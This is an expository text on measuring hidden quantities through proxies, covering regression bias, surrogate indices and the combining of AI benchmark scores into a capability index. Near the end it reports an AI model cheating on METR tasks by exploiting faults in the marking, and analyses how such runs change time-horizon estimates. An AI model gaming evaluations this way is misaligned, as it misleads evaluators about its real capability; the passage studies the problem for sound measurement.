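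If a proxy's error is purely random, regressing an outcome on the proxy gives the true slope multiplied by the share of the proxy's variance due to θ, however large the sample. That share is 0.67 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.33 for C. The best-weighted combination of the three has an error variance of 0.29, so its share is 1/1.29 = 0.78.

An analyst who knows the error variances can correct the attenuation by dividing the slope by the share of the proxy's variance that is due to θ. Or she can regress on the estimate that includes her prior knowledge, (2A + B + 0.5C)/4.5. The prior pulls extreme readings towards the mean by exactly enough to offset the attenuation, so the slope is 1. Either correction is enough only if θ is unrelated to the other predictors in the regression.

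### Leftover confounding

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether private tutoring in childhood, w, raises adult earnings. Earnings actually equal ability, θ, and tutoring has no effect. But abler children get more tutoring, so w and θ, which each have variance 1, correlate at 0.5. If she ignores ability, she will estimate an effect of 0.5. If she could control for ability itself, she would find none. Controlling for the proxy B instead gives an estimate of 0.29.

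B reflects ability only partly, so controlling for it removes only part of the confounding. The regression attributes some of the rest to tutoring. To see how much, let X be a proxy with error variance s, and let ρ be the correlation between w and θ. The regression chooses coefficients b for X and g for w so that its errors are uncorrelated with both variables. This requires

1 = b(1 + s) + gρ

ρ = bρ + g

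Solving the two equations gives

b = (1 − ρ²)/(1 + s − ρ²)

g = ρs/(1 + s − ρ²)

| Control for ability | Error variance (s) | Coefficient on the control (b) | False coefficient on tutoring (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.50 |
| C | 2 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| B | 1 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| A | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Best combination of A, B and C | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Ability itself | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The best combination has a correlation of 0.88 with ability, but it still leaves more than a quarter of the original bias. In a sample of only 100 people, the false coefficient of 0.14 would typically be 2.7 standard errors from zero, so most researchers would report that tutoring works.

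Adding proxies reduces the false coefficient on tutoring only slowly. It would take twelve proxies like B, with independent errors, to reduce it to 0.05. If their errors correlated with one another at 0.3, no number of them could bring it below 0.14. Rescaling the composite by including the prior raises the composite's own coefficient from 0.72 to 0.93 but leaves the coefficient on tutoring unchanged.

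### Why no index can fix every coefficient

Millimet and Paloyo generalise this problem. They take an ordinary regression,

y = α + βθ + γw + ε

and assume that it would give the right answers if the analyst could observe θ. She then replaces θ with a linear index, which is any weighted sum of its proxies. They prove that no such index can guarantee consistent estimates of both β and γ. An estimate is consistent if it approaches the true value as the sample grows. They call this a near-impossibility theorem because it has two exceptions.

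One exception is when w adds no information about θ beyond what the proxies provide. This is true if w is a treatment that researchers assigned at random, but rarely otherwise. The other is when the index's error is uncorrelated with w and its covariance with θ equals minus its variance, which means the index overstates low values of θ and understates high ones. The covariance condition isn't enough by itself. The estimate that includes the prior meets it, with a covariance of −0.22 and a variance of 0.22, but still gives tutoring a false coefficient of 0.14.

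Millimet and Paloyo then simulated data in which w had no effect, under various assumptions about the proxies, and tested for an effect. A sound test at the 5% level should find one 5% of the time. The table shows each method's highest false-positive rate across their main scenarios. In some of these scenarios, the proxies were on very different scales or left out important components.

| Method | Highest rate of false positives for w |
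|---|---|
| True θ | 6% |
| One proxy as an instrument for another | 24% |
| All proxies entered separately | 43% |
| Factor scores | 67% |
| First principal component, standardised proxies | 73% |
| Average of standardised proxies | 81% |
| Plain average | 97% |

These are worst cases, and the same methods sometimes gave rates close to 5%. But the averages and principal components that economists use most often had some of the highest rates. How a researcher measures θ therefore matters even if she is interested only in w.

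### When the choice of index changes the conclusion

The choice of index sometimes matters little in real data. Millimet and Paloyo reanalysed a 2015 study by Ortoleva and Snowberg of overconfidence and political beliefs in the United States. That study used principal components to build indices of overconfidence and news consumption. Replacing these with other indices left the sign of every main result unchanged. For example, a one-standard-deviation rise in overconfidence went with a shift of 0.20 to 0.22 towards conservative views.

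The estimates for news consumption were less stable. Three indices gave a conservative shift of 0.05 to 0.06, but a fourth gave 0.19. When Millimet and Paloyo entered the four news sources separately, the coefficient was 0.37 for radio and −0.14 for both newspapers and blogs. The indices had combined associations with opposite signs, so the result depended on how much weight each source received.

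Their analysis of the 2024 presidential election was much less stable. They related the health of 429 congressional districts to the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote since 2020, controlling for education and income. Of their 20 measures of poor health, 12 were formative, such as smoking, child poverty and lack of insurance, and 8 were reflective, such as frequent physical distress and early deaths. The results below use the average of the standardised measures.

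| Measures in the index | Change in Republican share when health is worse by one standard deviation | Coefficient on log median income |
|---|---|---|
| 12 formative | +2.0 points | 6.7 |
| 8 reflective | −1.2 points | −0.8 (not significant) |
| All 20 | +0.5 points (not significant) | 3.4 (not significant) |

A researcher could reasonably have chosen any of these indices. She would report that Republicans gained more in less healthy districts if she used the first, and that they gained less there if she used the second.

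The weights were not the main reason for the change of sign. Four ways of weighting the 12 formative measures gave estimates between 2.0 and 2.3 points. Weights mattered more when an index mixed both kinds of measure, where the same four methods gave estimates from 0.1 to 2.1 points. Millimet and Paloyo suggest that the causes of poor health and its results may be related to voting in different ways. If so, "community health" is not a single quantity in this analysis, and the researcher should report causes and results separately.

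A researcher can avoid assuming that an index equals the hidden quantity by making claims only about the index. If she claims only that a particular health score predicts votes, the score doesn't need to equal health. But she then can't interpret its coefficient as the effect of health, and she still has to show that the rest of her regression makes sense with the score in it.

### Entering all the proxies and adding their coefficients

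Lubotsky and Wittenberg recommend entering every proxy in the regression and adding up the coefficients afterwards, instead of building an index. If y equals θ and there are no other variables, the coefficients on A, B and C are 0.44, 0.22 and 0.11. They add up to 0.78, the same slope that the best-weighted combination gives.

This works because the regression chooses the weights that best predict the outcome. If the proxies are related to the outcome only through θ, those weights also best measure θ. The analyst does not need to know the error variances or whether the errors are correlated. If the proxies have different scales, she multiplies each coefficient by that proxy's scale relative to the first. She can estimate this ratio by dividing the proxy's covariance with the outcome by the first proxy's.

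Lubotsky and Wittenberg prove that, in a large sample, no sum of the proxies with weights chosen in advance can reduce attenuation more than this method does. Some attenuation remains, however, and in the tutoring example the method leaves the same false coefficient of 0.14 as the best combination.

The proxies must be reflective and must have no effect of their own on the outcome. If listening to political radio itself makes people more conservative, the sum of the four coefficients does not measure the effect of news consumption alone. But readers can still draw their own conclusions from the separate coefficients, which they could not recover from an index.

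### Using one proxy as an instrument for another

An analyst with at least two reflective proxies can remove the bias altogether. The analyst predicts B from A and w, then uses the prediction in place of B in the regression. Statisticians call A an instrument. If the errors in A and B are independent, A can predict only the part of B that reflects θ, so the prediction excludes B's error. In the tutoring example, this gives the correct coefficients, 1 for ability and 0 for tutoring.

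The economists Ashenfelter and Krueger, whom Millimet and Paloyo cite, asked twins about each other's schooling as well as their own, so that one report could serve as an instrument for the other. The method fails if the twins make the same mistake, for example by both counting a course that neither completed.

If the two errors have covariance c, the earlier formulas still apply, with c in place of s. For c = 0.4, the coefficient on ability is 0.65 and the false coefficient on tutoring is 0.17. Entering A, B and C separately gives almost the same coefficients, 0.66 and 0.17. Using C as the instrument for A still gives the correct coefficients, 1 and 0, because C's error is independent. An analyst with several proxies should therefore try different pairs, since a large difference between the results suggests that some errors are related.

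Instruments also make the estimates less precise, especially when the proxies are only weakly related. A formative proxy can't normally be an instrument for another, because each is a component of the quantity. Blundell and colleagues combined both kinds of proxy by using objective, formative measures of health as instruments for people's own ratings. This works even if the objective measures leave out some components of health, but they must be unrelated to the errors in people's ratings.

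### Modelling the proxies and the outcome together

A structural equation model estimates the measurement model and the regression together. It estimates the error variances from the covariances among the proxies, as the three-proxy formula does, and uses them to correct the coefficients on both θ and w. Both coefficient estimates are consistent if the model's assumptions hold. Like the formula, it normally needs at least three proxies whose errors are unrelated to one another, and these errors must also be unrelated to w and to the unexplained part of the outcome.

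A simpler version, which epidemiologists call regression calibration, estimates θ from w as well as from the proxies. In the tutoring example the estimate is

(2A + B + 0.5C + 0.67w) / 4.83

A regression of earnings on this estimate and w gives coefficients of 1 and 0. This is consistent with the near-impossibility theorem, which covers only indices built from the proxies. But the analyst has to know the error variances, and her corrections will be wrong if she has mistaken shared error for θ. If she has good evidence that the errors are independent, she should probably use an instrument or a joint model. Without that evidence, she is safer entering the proxies separately and stating that some bias remains.

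### When the latent quantity is the outcome

Random error does less harm when the proxy is the outcome. Suppose an experimenter randomly assigns half of the participants to a treatment that raises θ by 0.3. The average difference between the groups will be 0.3 whether she measures the outcome with A, B or C, because the errors average zero in both groups. But the errors make the estimate less precise. B has twice the variance of θ, so an experiment that uses B needs twice as many participants as one that measures θ directly to estimate the effect equally well. An experiment that uses the best combination of A, B and C needs only 1.29 times as many.

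More measures can therefore be a better investment than more participants. Fu and Green (2025), in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, consider an experimenter with 500 participants, one measure and $5,000 left to spend. Each additional participant costs $10 and each additional measure $1,000. If θ accounts for about 75% of each measure's variance, she should add one measure and 400 participants. If it accounts for about 40%, she should add two measures and 300 participants, which lowers the variance of her estimate by about a quarter compared with spending everything on participants. This calculation assumes that the measures' errors are independent.

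Researchers often report effects in standard deviations of an index, so the number depends partly on how much the index varies. The same effect of 0.3 is 0.24 standard deviations measured with A and 0.17 measured with C, because C has more noise. Two experiments with identical effects could therefore appear to disagree. The effect would also look larger in a group of similar people than in a varied one. Fu and Green recommend expressing θ in the units of one of the measures. To find the conversion factor for a second measure, an analyst can divide the treatment's effect on it by the treatment's effect on the first, provided that the treatment has an effect.

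A treatment that changes how people answer causes a more serious problem. Suppose a course raises participants' well-being by 0.1, but gratitude to the teachers also leads them to rate themselves 0.2 higher. The measured effect will be 0.3. Recruiting more people will not correct this, and neither will adding questions that gratitude affects in the same way.

Fu and Green's main example is an experiment by Kalla and Broockman, in which canvassers talked with American voters about undocumented immigrants. One group had a full conversation that included a non-judgmental exchange of stories, and another had a shorter conversation without the exchange. The experimenters measured the outcome in surveys that did not mention the canvassers' visit, so participants had less reason to give the answers a canvasser would want. They used two outcome scales, one for attitudes towards immigrants and one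 for views on policy.

Fu and Green treated both scales as measures of one latent attitude, expressed in the units of the attitude scale. The full conversation raised it by 0.43, with a standard error of 0.10, and the short one by 0.09, with a similar standard error. Adjusting for the attitudes participants had expressed beforehand made these estimates precise. Without that adjustment, the standard error for the full conversation was 0.21, and reducing it to 0.10 would have required more than four times as many participants.

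They also tested the assumption of a single latent attitude. One unit of that attitude corresponded to 1.55 units on the policy scale, so the full conversation should have raised the policy scale by 0.43 × 1.55 = 0.67, and the estimated increase was 0.69. Another test checked whether the scales worked the same way in all three groups. Its p-value was 0.17, which is weak evidence of a difference but does not rule one out. Neither test would detect a treatment that made people exaggerate proportionally on both scales. The best protection against that was to keep the surveys separate from the canvassing, or to measure something other than what people say.

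### Predicting long-term effects from short-term results

Sometimes the outcome can be observed, but only after years. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several short-term outcomes into a prediction of the long-term one. The method uses two datasets. The first comes from an experiment and contains the treatment and the short-term outcomes. The second contains short-term and long-term outcomes for other people, with no information about treatment.

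Suppose an experiment finds that smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 marks and reading scores by 2. In older school records, each extra mark in mathematics goes with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of graduating, and each extra mark in reading with a 0.3 percentage point higher chance. The estimated effect of smaller classes on graduation is then 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points. The weights come from how well the scores predict graduation, so nobody has to judge which score matters more.

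Treatment must be random, or as good as random once the analyst adjusts for people's background characteristics. The method also depends on surrogacy, which is Prentice's criterion applied to the whole set of short-term outcomes. Among people with the same short-term outcomes and background, the long-term outcome must not depend on treatment. The short-term outcomes must also predict the long-term one in the same way in both datasets, an assumption called comparability. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes surrogacy and comparability as two forms of stability, the first between treated and untreated people and the second between datasets.

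Surrogacy is usually the hardest assumption to defend, and the analyst cannot test it with the data divided in this way. Using several short-term outcomes makes it more plausible, because together they are likely to capture more of the ways a treatment works. But smaller classes may also improve children's behaviour and raise their later earnings in ways that test scores miss.

Surrogacy can fail even if the short-term outcomes carry the whole effect, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains. Something unrecorded, such as motivation, may affect both the short-term and the long-term outcome. Let U be motivation, S early employment and Y later employment, and suppose that in the older data

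S = U + e

Y = 0.5S + U

where U and e are independent and have variance 1. A regression of Y on S then gives a slope of 1, because people who find work early also tend to be more motivated. A programme that raises S by 1 without changing motivation would raise Y by only 0.5, so the surrogate index would predict twice the true effect. In worse cases it can even get the sign wrong, as in the surrogate paradox.

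Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California, run as a randomised experiment in four places. They set aside the long-term results for Riverside and treated it as a new experiment. They used the short-term and long-term outcomes from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had received training, and then predicted the programme's effect on employment in Riverside over nine years.

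An estimate based on an index of employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first six quarters was close to the effect the experiment had found, and its standard error was 35% smaller than that of the direct estimate. The index can be more precise because it leaves out later changes in employment that the short-term outcomes do not predict, which are mostly noise when estimating the effect of training.

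The test was favourable in some ways. The older data came from the same programme in the same state, which made comparability more likely, and early employment is closely related to later employment. Athey and colleagues also had the nine-year results, so they could see that six quarters were enough. A researcher with a new programme would not know how many quarters were enough. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a library of surrogate indices that have matched long-term results in past studies, so that later researchers can choose one with a track record for their kind of programme.

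Technology companies face the same problem when they test a product change for two weeks but care about its effect over years. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which draws on their experience, distinguishes indices estimated from observational data from those estimated from experiments. Companies can estimate the second kind from how short-term effects related to long-term ones in past experiments, much as statisticians compare surrogate and true outcomes across drug trials. This avoids the kind of confounding that motivation caused above, but it requires many past experiments with long-term results, and the relationship may be different for a new kind of change.

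## Combining benchmark scores to measure AI capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. An AI system's score is a reflective proxy for its ability, since ability in mathematics, for example, is supposed to produce right answers to mathematics problems. Several other things also affect the score, though developers often publish it as if it were the ability itself.

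### How a score comes apart from ability

Most benchmarks are public, and language models learn from text on the internet, so a model may have been trained on the questions. Suppose a model can solve half of a benchmark's problems unaided and has memorized the answers to a random fifth of them. It will score 20% from memory plus half of the remaining 80%, for a total of 60% instead of 50%. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites studies in which paraphrasing the questions, or changing the names in arithmetic problems, changed scores drastically.

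Developers can also train a model on material that resembles a benchmark without containing it. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the training data of newer models increasingly reflect benchmark tasks. Part of the rise in scores may therefore come from better preparation for the benchmarks, which would appear in the basic equation as an offset that grows with time.

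A benchmark's marking can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that OpenAI released in 2024, contains 500 software problems from real projects. A system reads a description of a fault or missing feature and edits the code, and automatic tests check whether the edit works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed to solve them. It found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that rejected correct solutions, and that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, and in September Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated it "Flawed".

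The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI picked as most likely to be faulty. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If the faulty tests rejected every correct solution and all the other tests were sound, a system could score at most about 84% by skill alone. A system that remembered the original programmers' edits could score higher, because the tests accept those edits. Differences between systems near the top of the scale may therefore reflect memory more than skill.

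A benchmark score also depends on the software around the model. A language model only produces text. A program called a harness or scaffold gives it tools, passes the results back to it and controls how much of its earlier work stays in its input. Someone who uses the model with a different harness may therefore get results that differ from the published score.

Finally, the tasks may cover only a small part of the ability, or nobody may have defined the ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks with the help of 29 experts. About half of the benchmarks were meant to measure abstract qualities such as reasoning or harmlessness but didn't define them clearly, and only 16% of the studies used statistical tests to compare models. Such tests would often change the conclusion. If two systems score 80% and 82% on separate samples of 500 questions, the 2-point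 difference has a standard error of 2.5 points, so it could be due to chance.

### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

Each benchmark can be faulty in many ways, so it makes sense to combine several. An average is the obvious way to combine them, but its weights can be accidental. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A plain average over questions gives law almost six times the weight of chemistry, though nobody decided that law was a better sign of general ability.

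A bigger difficulty is that different systems are tested on different benchmarks. Systems from 2020 would score almost nothing on today's hardest tests, and today's systems get nearly everything right on the tests from 2020. Averaging whatever scores each system has would underrate the systems tested on harder benchmarks.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, deal with this by estimating the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the systems together. Their method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each system has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

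score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A system whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope says how quickly scores rise as ability increases. This is the Rasch model described earlier with a slope added, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Taking the log odds of a score gives a simpler form:

log(score / (1 − score)) = α(C − D)

Suppose we test four systems, each on one or both of two benchmarks. We fix the scale by setting the easier benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.

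| System | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | – | 0 |
| Q | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| R | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| S | – | 88% | 3 |

The abilities of P, Q and R are the log odds of their scores on the easy benchmark. On the hard benchmark, the log odds of Q and R give α(1 − D) = −2 and α(2 − D) = 0, so the benchmark's difficulty D is 2 and its slope α is 2. System S has log odds of 2 on the hard benchmark, so 2(C − 2) = 2 and its ability C is 3. The method places P and S three units apart even though they have no test in common. It predicts that P would score about 2% on the hard benchmark and S about 95% on the easy one.

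This comparison depends entirely on Q and R, the only systems to take both tests. If Q had memorised some of the answers to the hard benchmark and scored 27% on it, the estimated slope would fall to 1 and the estimated ability of S would rise from 3 to 4. Benchmark answers that leak into one system's training data can therefore change the estimate for another system.

Ho and colleagues fitted their equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with three or fewer scores, and set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. The leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67).

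A benchmark is most informative about systems that score near the middle. With a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 51% means a gain of 0.04 units of ability, while a rise from 98% to 99% means a gain of 0.7, so a single disputed answer near the top can greatly change the ability estimate. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that varying the difficulty of the questions lets a benchmark cover a wider range of ability, but with less precision than questions of similar difficulty give over a narrow range. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had yet done well on them.

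### The latest values

To make the published index easier to read, Epoch AI rescales it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index includes only models with at least four benchmark scores. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

The 7-point gap between those two figures may not be exact. Epoch fits all the data together, so a new benchmark or new scores can shift the value of a model whose own scores haven't changed. Epoch also changed the method in 2026. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) says the new version gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

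Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, argues that the new version's results depend on how Epoch treats perfect scores. This could happen because only infinite ability produces a score of exactly 100% in the equation above, so an analyst who works with log odds has to replace 100% with a slightly lower score. Using 99% gives log odds of 4.6, while 99.9% gives 6.9. The problem gets worse as more systems get perfect scores on more benchmarks.

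### What a single scale assumes

Ho and colleagues say that no single number captures everything an AI model can do. They use one because it is simple, then check how well it predicts benchmark scores. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounts for 81% of the variation on average. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

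Greg Burnham, whom Ho and colleagues cite, applied principal component analysis to nearly the same data and found that two components explained most of the variation. One was close to the general ability that the index measures. The other combined strength in coding with weakness in vision and mathematics, and he called it "Claudiness" because this pattern is common in Claude models.

Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being very good in its own field, so someone choosing a system for a particular job should look at the relevant benchmarks first. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

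The weights still depend partly on arbitrary choices, such as how questions are grouped into benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would give the same questions about twice the influence. Adding more benchmarks also doesn't cancel an error they all share. If developers everywhere train their models on material like the tests, the index will rise along with the scores. Epoch AI sees some evidence that companies releasing open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) do this more aggressively, in which case the index understates how far their models lag behind the others.

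Then there are the distances between scores. Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so that a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions determine these intervals, as they do for IQ. The algebra supports the objection. Let C′ = e^C and D′ = e^D. The equation becomes

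score = 1 / (1 + (D′/C′)^α)

If we replace each ability with its exponential and adjust the model's formula to match, the model predicts exactly the same scores, so no benchmark result could favour one version over the other. But abilities of 1, 2 and 3 become 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, and steady progress turns into accelerating progress. The order of the systems stays the same.

Claims about acceleration therefore need a justification for the scale used, as well as good data. Ho and colleagues found that the leading models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. On simulated data with no acceleration, their method wrongly reported one 38% of the time. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study.

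One way to give the index's units meaning is to relate them to an outside measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a system's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In Ho and colleagues' comparison, estimated ability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, accounted for 75%, and the median for individual benchmarks was 62%. The composite did better than most of its component benchmarks, as expected if their errors partly cancel. But estimated ability and time horizon both rise with a model's release date, and two rising series will correlate even if they measure different things. Comparing models released at about the same time would be a harder test, much as comparing year-to-year changes was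 for tree rings.

### Does the main factor measure ability or size?

Other researchers have inferred the number of abilities from the data. They apply factor analysis or principal component analysis to a table of scores and usually find one dominant factor. Kearns suspected that this factor mostly reflected a model's size, which is the number of parameters, or adjustable values, set during training. Larger models generally do better on almost everything, a pattern researchers call a scaling law.

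He took 4,395 open models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of test results, and their scores on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The subtasks include spotting sarcasm, counting objects and naming the shape that a piece of code draws. He compared two existing approaches with one of his own.

A standard factor model does not include size. Its largest factor explained 72% of the variation that the subtasks shared, and size explained 47% of the variation in that factor. Observational scaling laws, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treat principal components as the abilities and use them to predict scores on new tasks. In a typical run, the first component explained 76% of the variation in scores, and size explained 53% of the variation in that component.

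Kearns's structured capabilities model lets size influence each ability, lets the abilities influence the scores, and leaves room for error in each subtask:

ability = w × log(size) + everything else that affects it

log[(score − c) / (1 − score)] = weighted sum of abilities + error

Here c is the score a system would get by guessing. If each question has four options, c is 0.25, and a score of 62.5%, halfway between c and a perfect score, becomes 0.

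This model produced three substantial factors, which explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The largest related to simple counting and parsing, the next to reasoning and to tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and the smallest to tasks with many steps, such as tracking objects as people swap them. Including size improved the results on two standard measures that reward a good fit and penalise extra parameters, but slightly worsened measures of absolute fit.

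Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in earlier work is best explained as a proxy for size, but his results support a weaker claim. When he used the log-odds formula for the scores but left size out, the factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as when he included it. The dominant factor therefore broke up because he changed the formula, not because he added size.

A factor can correlate with model size and still measure ability, just as a good reading test correlates with children's age. Among models of the same size, those that do better on one subtask tend to do better on others. The average correlation between subtasks was 0.64, and it fell only to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted. The remaining correlation could reflect both ability and shared error, such as a tendency to handle multiple-choice questions well.

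Kearns then tested how well the estimated abilities predict scores. He withheld one subtask at a time, estimated the abilities from the other 18, and used the lowest-scoring 80% of models on the withheld subtask to predict the scores of the top 20%.

| Method | Average squared error on the top 20% |
|---|---|
| Size alone | 3.56 |
| Observational scaling law | 1.47 |
| Structured capabilities model | 1.16 |

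Both methods that use other test scores did far better than size alone, which is further evidence that the scores contain information beyond size. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). The structured model had the lower error on 12 of the 19 subtasks. If the methods were equally good, it would do so on 12 or more about 18% of the time. About 70% of its advantage came from one subtask, on the order of events in time. Without that subtask, its average error is 0.89, compared with 0.99 for the other method.

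These results may not apply to current systems. The leaderboard closed in March 2025 because its tests did not assess newer reasoning and agentic abilities, and all the subtasks Kearns used were multiple-choice. Many models on such leaderboards are also near-copies of one another. Ilić and Gignac's earlier study of the same leaderboard began with 3,862 models and kept 591 after removing redundant ones, so the 4,395 models provide less independent evidence than 4,395 unrelated models would. As König and colleagues note, companies routinely keep the parameter counts of proprietary models secret, so nobody outside those companies could fit Kearns's statistical model to the systems people most want to measure.

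### Giving AI systems tests built for people

Developers often report that a model passed a bar exam or scored well on an IQ test. Sühr and colleagues argue that such scores don't show that a model has the trait the test measures in people. They compare giving a model these tests to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of 0 wouldn't mean that the robot had died.

Test designers choose and weight their questions by studying how people's answers vary. AI models' answers may relate to one another differently, so the same total score could mean something different for a model. Researchers can check this by testing for measurement invariance between people and AI models. Sühr and colleagues think that nobody should interpret the models' scores as human traits until researchers have done so, and they want researchers to develop tests specifically for AI.

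Personality questionnaires can produce misleading scores when a model gives the same answer to every statement. Designers often pair statements such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet" and reverse the scoring of the second. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to both gets 4 for the first and 2 for the second, an average of 3. Human averages on one such questionnaire range from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model would look like it had a normal human personality.

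The argument is less damaging to exams that test knowledge or skill. A model's score on a law exam still measures how well the model answers similar questions, which may be all a user wants to know. But the score alone can't support the usual inference that whoever passes can also interview a client and notice a missing document. People who pass have generally acquired such skills, but that correlation comes from how people learn. A developer who wants to claim those skills for a model has to test them directly.

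### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve, and the system has to work out the rules. On September 3, 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The two scores differ by 37 points because they are defined differently, and an analyst should check definitions first in any conflict. The 62.7% comes from the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's systems. The 99.9% comes from its Provider Adapter harness, which let Astra use features OpenAI had designed for managing what stays in the model's context during a long session. Chance is a poor explanation for the gap, because even if each score were an average over only 50 independent environments, the standard error of the lower one would be at most 6.8 points.

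Astra scored 62.7% with common software and 99.9% with OpenAI's, so the two scores measure different quantities. Their average, 81.3%, would not describe any system that someone could run. Which score to use depends on the question. The foundation scored Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% in July, and it treats 62.7% as the comparable score for Astra. Comparing the July score with 99.9% would mix the improvement in the model with the effect of the added software. The 99.9% is more relevant to a customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's features, provided that their tasks resemble the games.

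However, common software may suit one company's systems better than another's. Running each leading system under both arrangements would show how much of a ranking comes from the software. Anyone who includes ARC-AGI-3 in a composite must also choose which score to enter. The choice matters more than it appears from the percentages, because the log odds are 0.5 for 62.7% and 6.9 for 99.9%.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

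In June 2026 METR published three time horizons for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because the result depended on how it counted runs in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting a fault in the marking instead of doing the task. The time horizon was 11.3 hours with those runs counted as failures, 71 hours with them left out and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. Counting cheating runs as failures always gives the lowest success rate, and counting them as successes always gives the highest.

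A hypothetical example shows how a modest number of disputed runs can produce such a wide range. Suppose a system makes 100 attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It succeeds without cheating in 40, fails in 40 and cheats in 20. If the odds of success halve each time task length quadruples, the time horizon is 16 hours multiplied by the square of the odds of success on these 16-hour tasks.

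| Treatment of the 20 cheated runs | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 40% | 7 hours |
| Leave out | 50% | 16 hours |
| Count as successes | 60% | 36 hours |

A 20-point change in the success rate corresponds to a fivefold change in the time horizon, because success declines only slowly as tasks get longer.

Each way of scoring runs in which the system cheated measures something different. Counting them as failures measures how long a task the system can be relied on to complete as intended. Counting them as successes measures how long a task it can get marked as passed by any means, which might interest someone worried about misuse of a faulty test but is a poor measure of useful work. Leaving them out is meant to measure what the system could do if cheating were impossible, but this works only if those runs would otherwise have turned out like the rest. If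 the system cheats mainly on tasks it can't do, leaving those runs out overstates its capability.

The evaluator can find out by fixing the faulty tasks and repeating the disputed runs. If the system in the example then succeeded in 5 of the 20, its success rate would be 45% and its time horizon would be about 11 hours, which is closer to the strict figure than to the figure that excludes the disputed runs.

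Unlike the two scores for Astra, METR's figures also contain a large ordinary error. METR said in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Both 71 hours and 270 hours come from extending a fitted curve well beyond the range where it has good data, and METR did not consider the June figures robust. Better rules about cheating would settle which quantity the number refers to, but METR would need longer tasks to check whether a figure such as 71 hours is right.

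## Optimising a single proxy

An employer who hires the applicant with the highest test score is optimising a proxy, and so is a developer who trains an AI system to raise its score. Both will usually end up with a score that overstates the latent quantity, even if nobody cheats. The shortfall is often modest and easy to predict, but under some conditions raising the proxy further lowers the latent quantity.

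### Why the winner disappoints

Proxy B equals θ plus an independent error, and both have variance 1. If both are normally distributed, an applicant who scores 4 on B has an expected θ of 2 and an expected error of 2. High scorers tend to have both a high θ and an error in their favour, so an employer who picks the top scorer selects for both.

Suppose he tests 100 applicants with B and hires the top scorer. On average she scores 3.5 and has a θ of 1.8. If he could see θ and hire the applicant with the highest value, that applicant's θ would average 2.5.

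| Applicants | Winner's average score on B | Winner's average θ | Average θ if the employer could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
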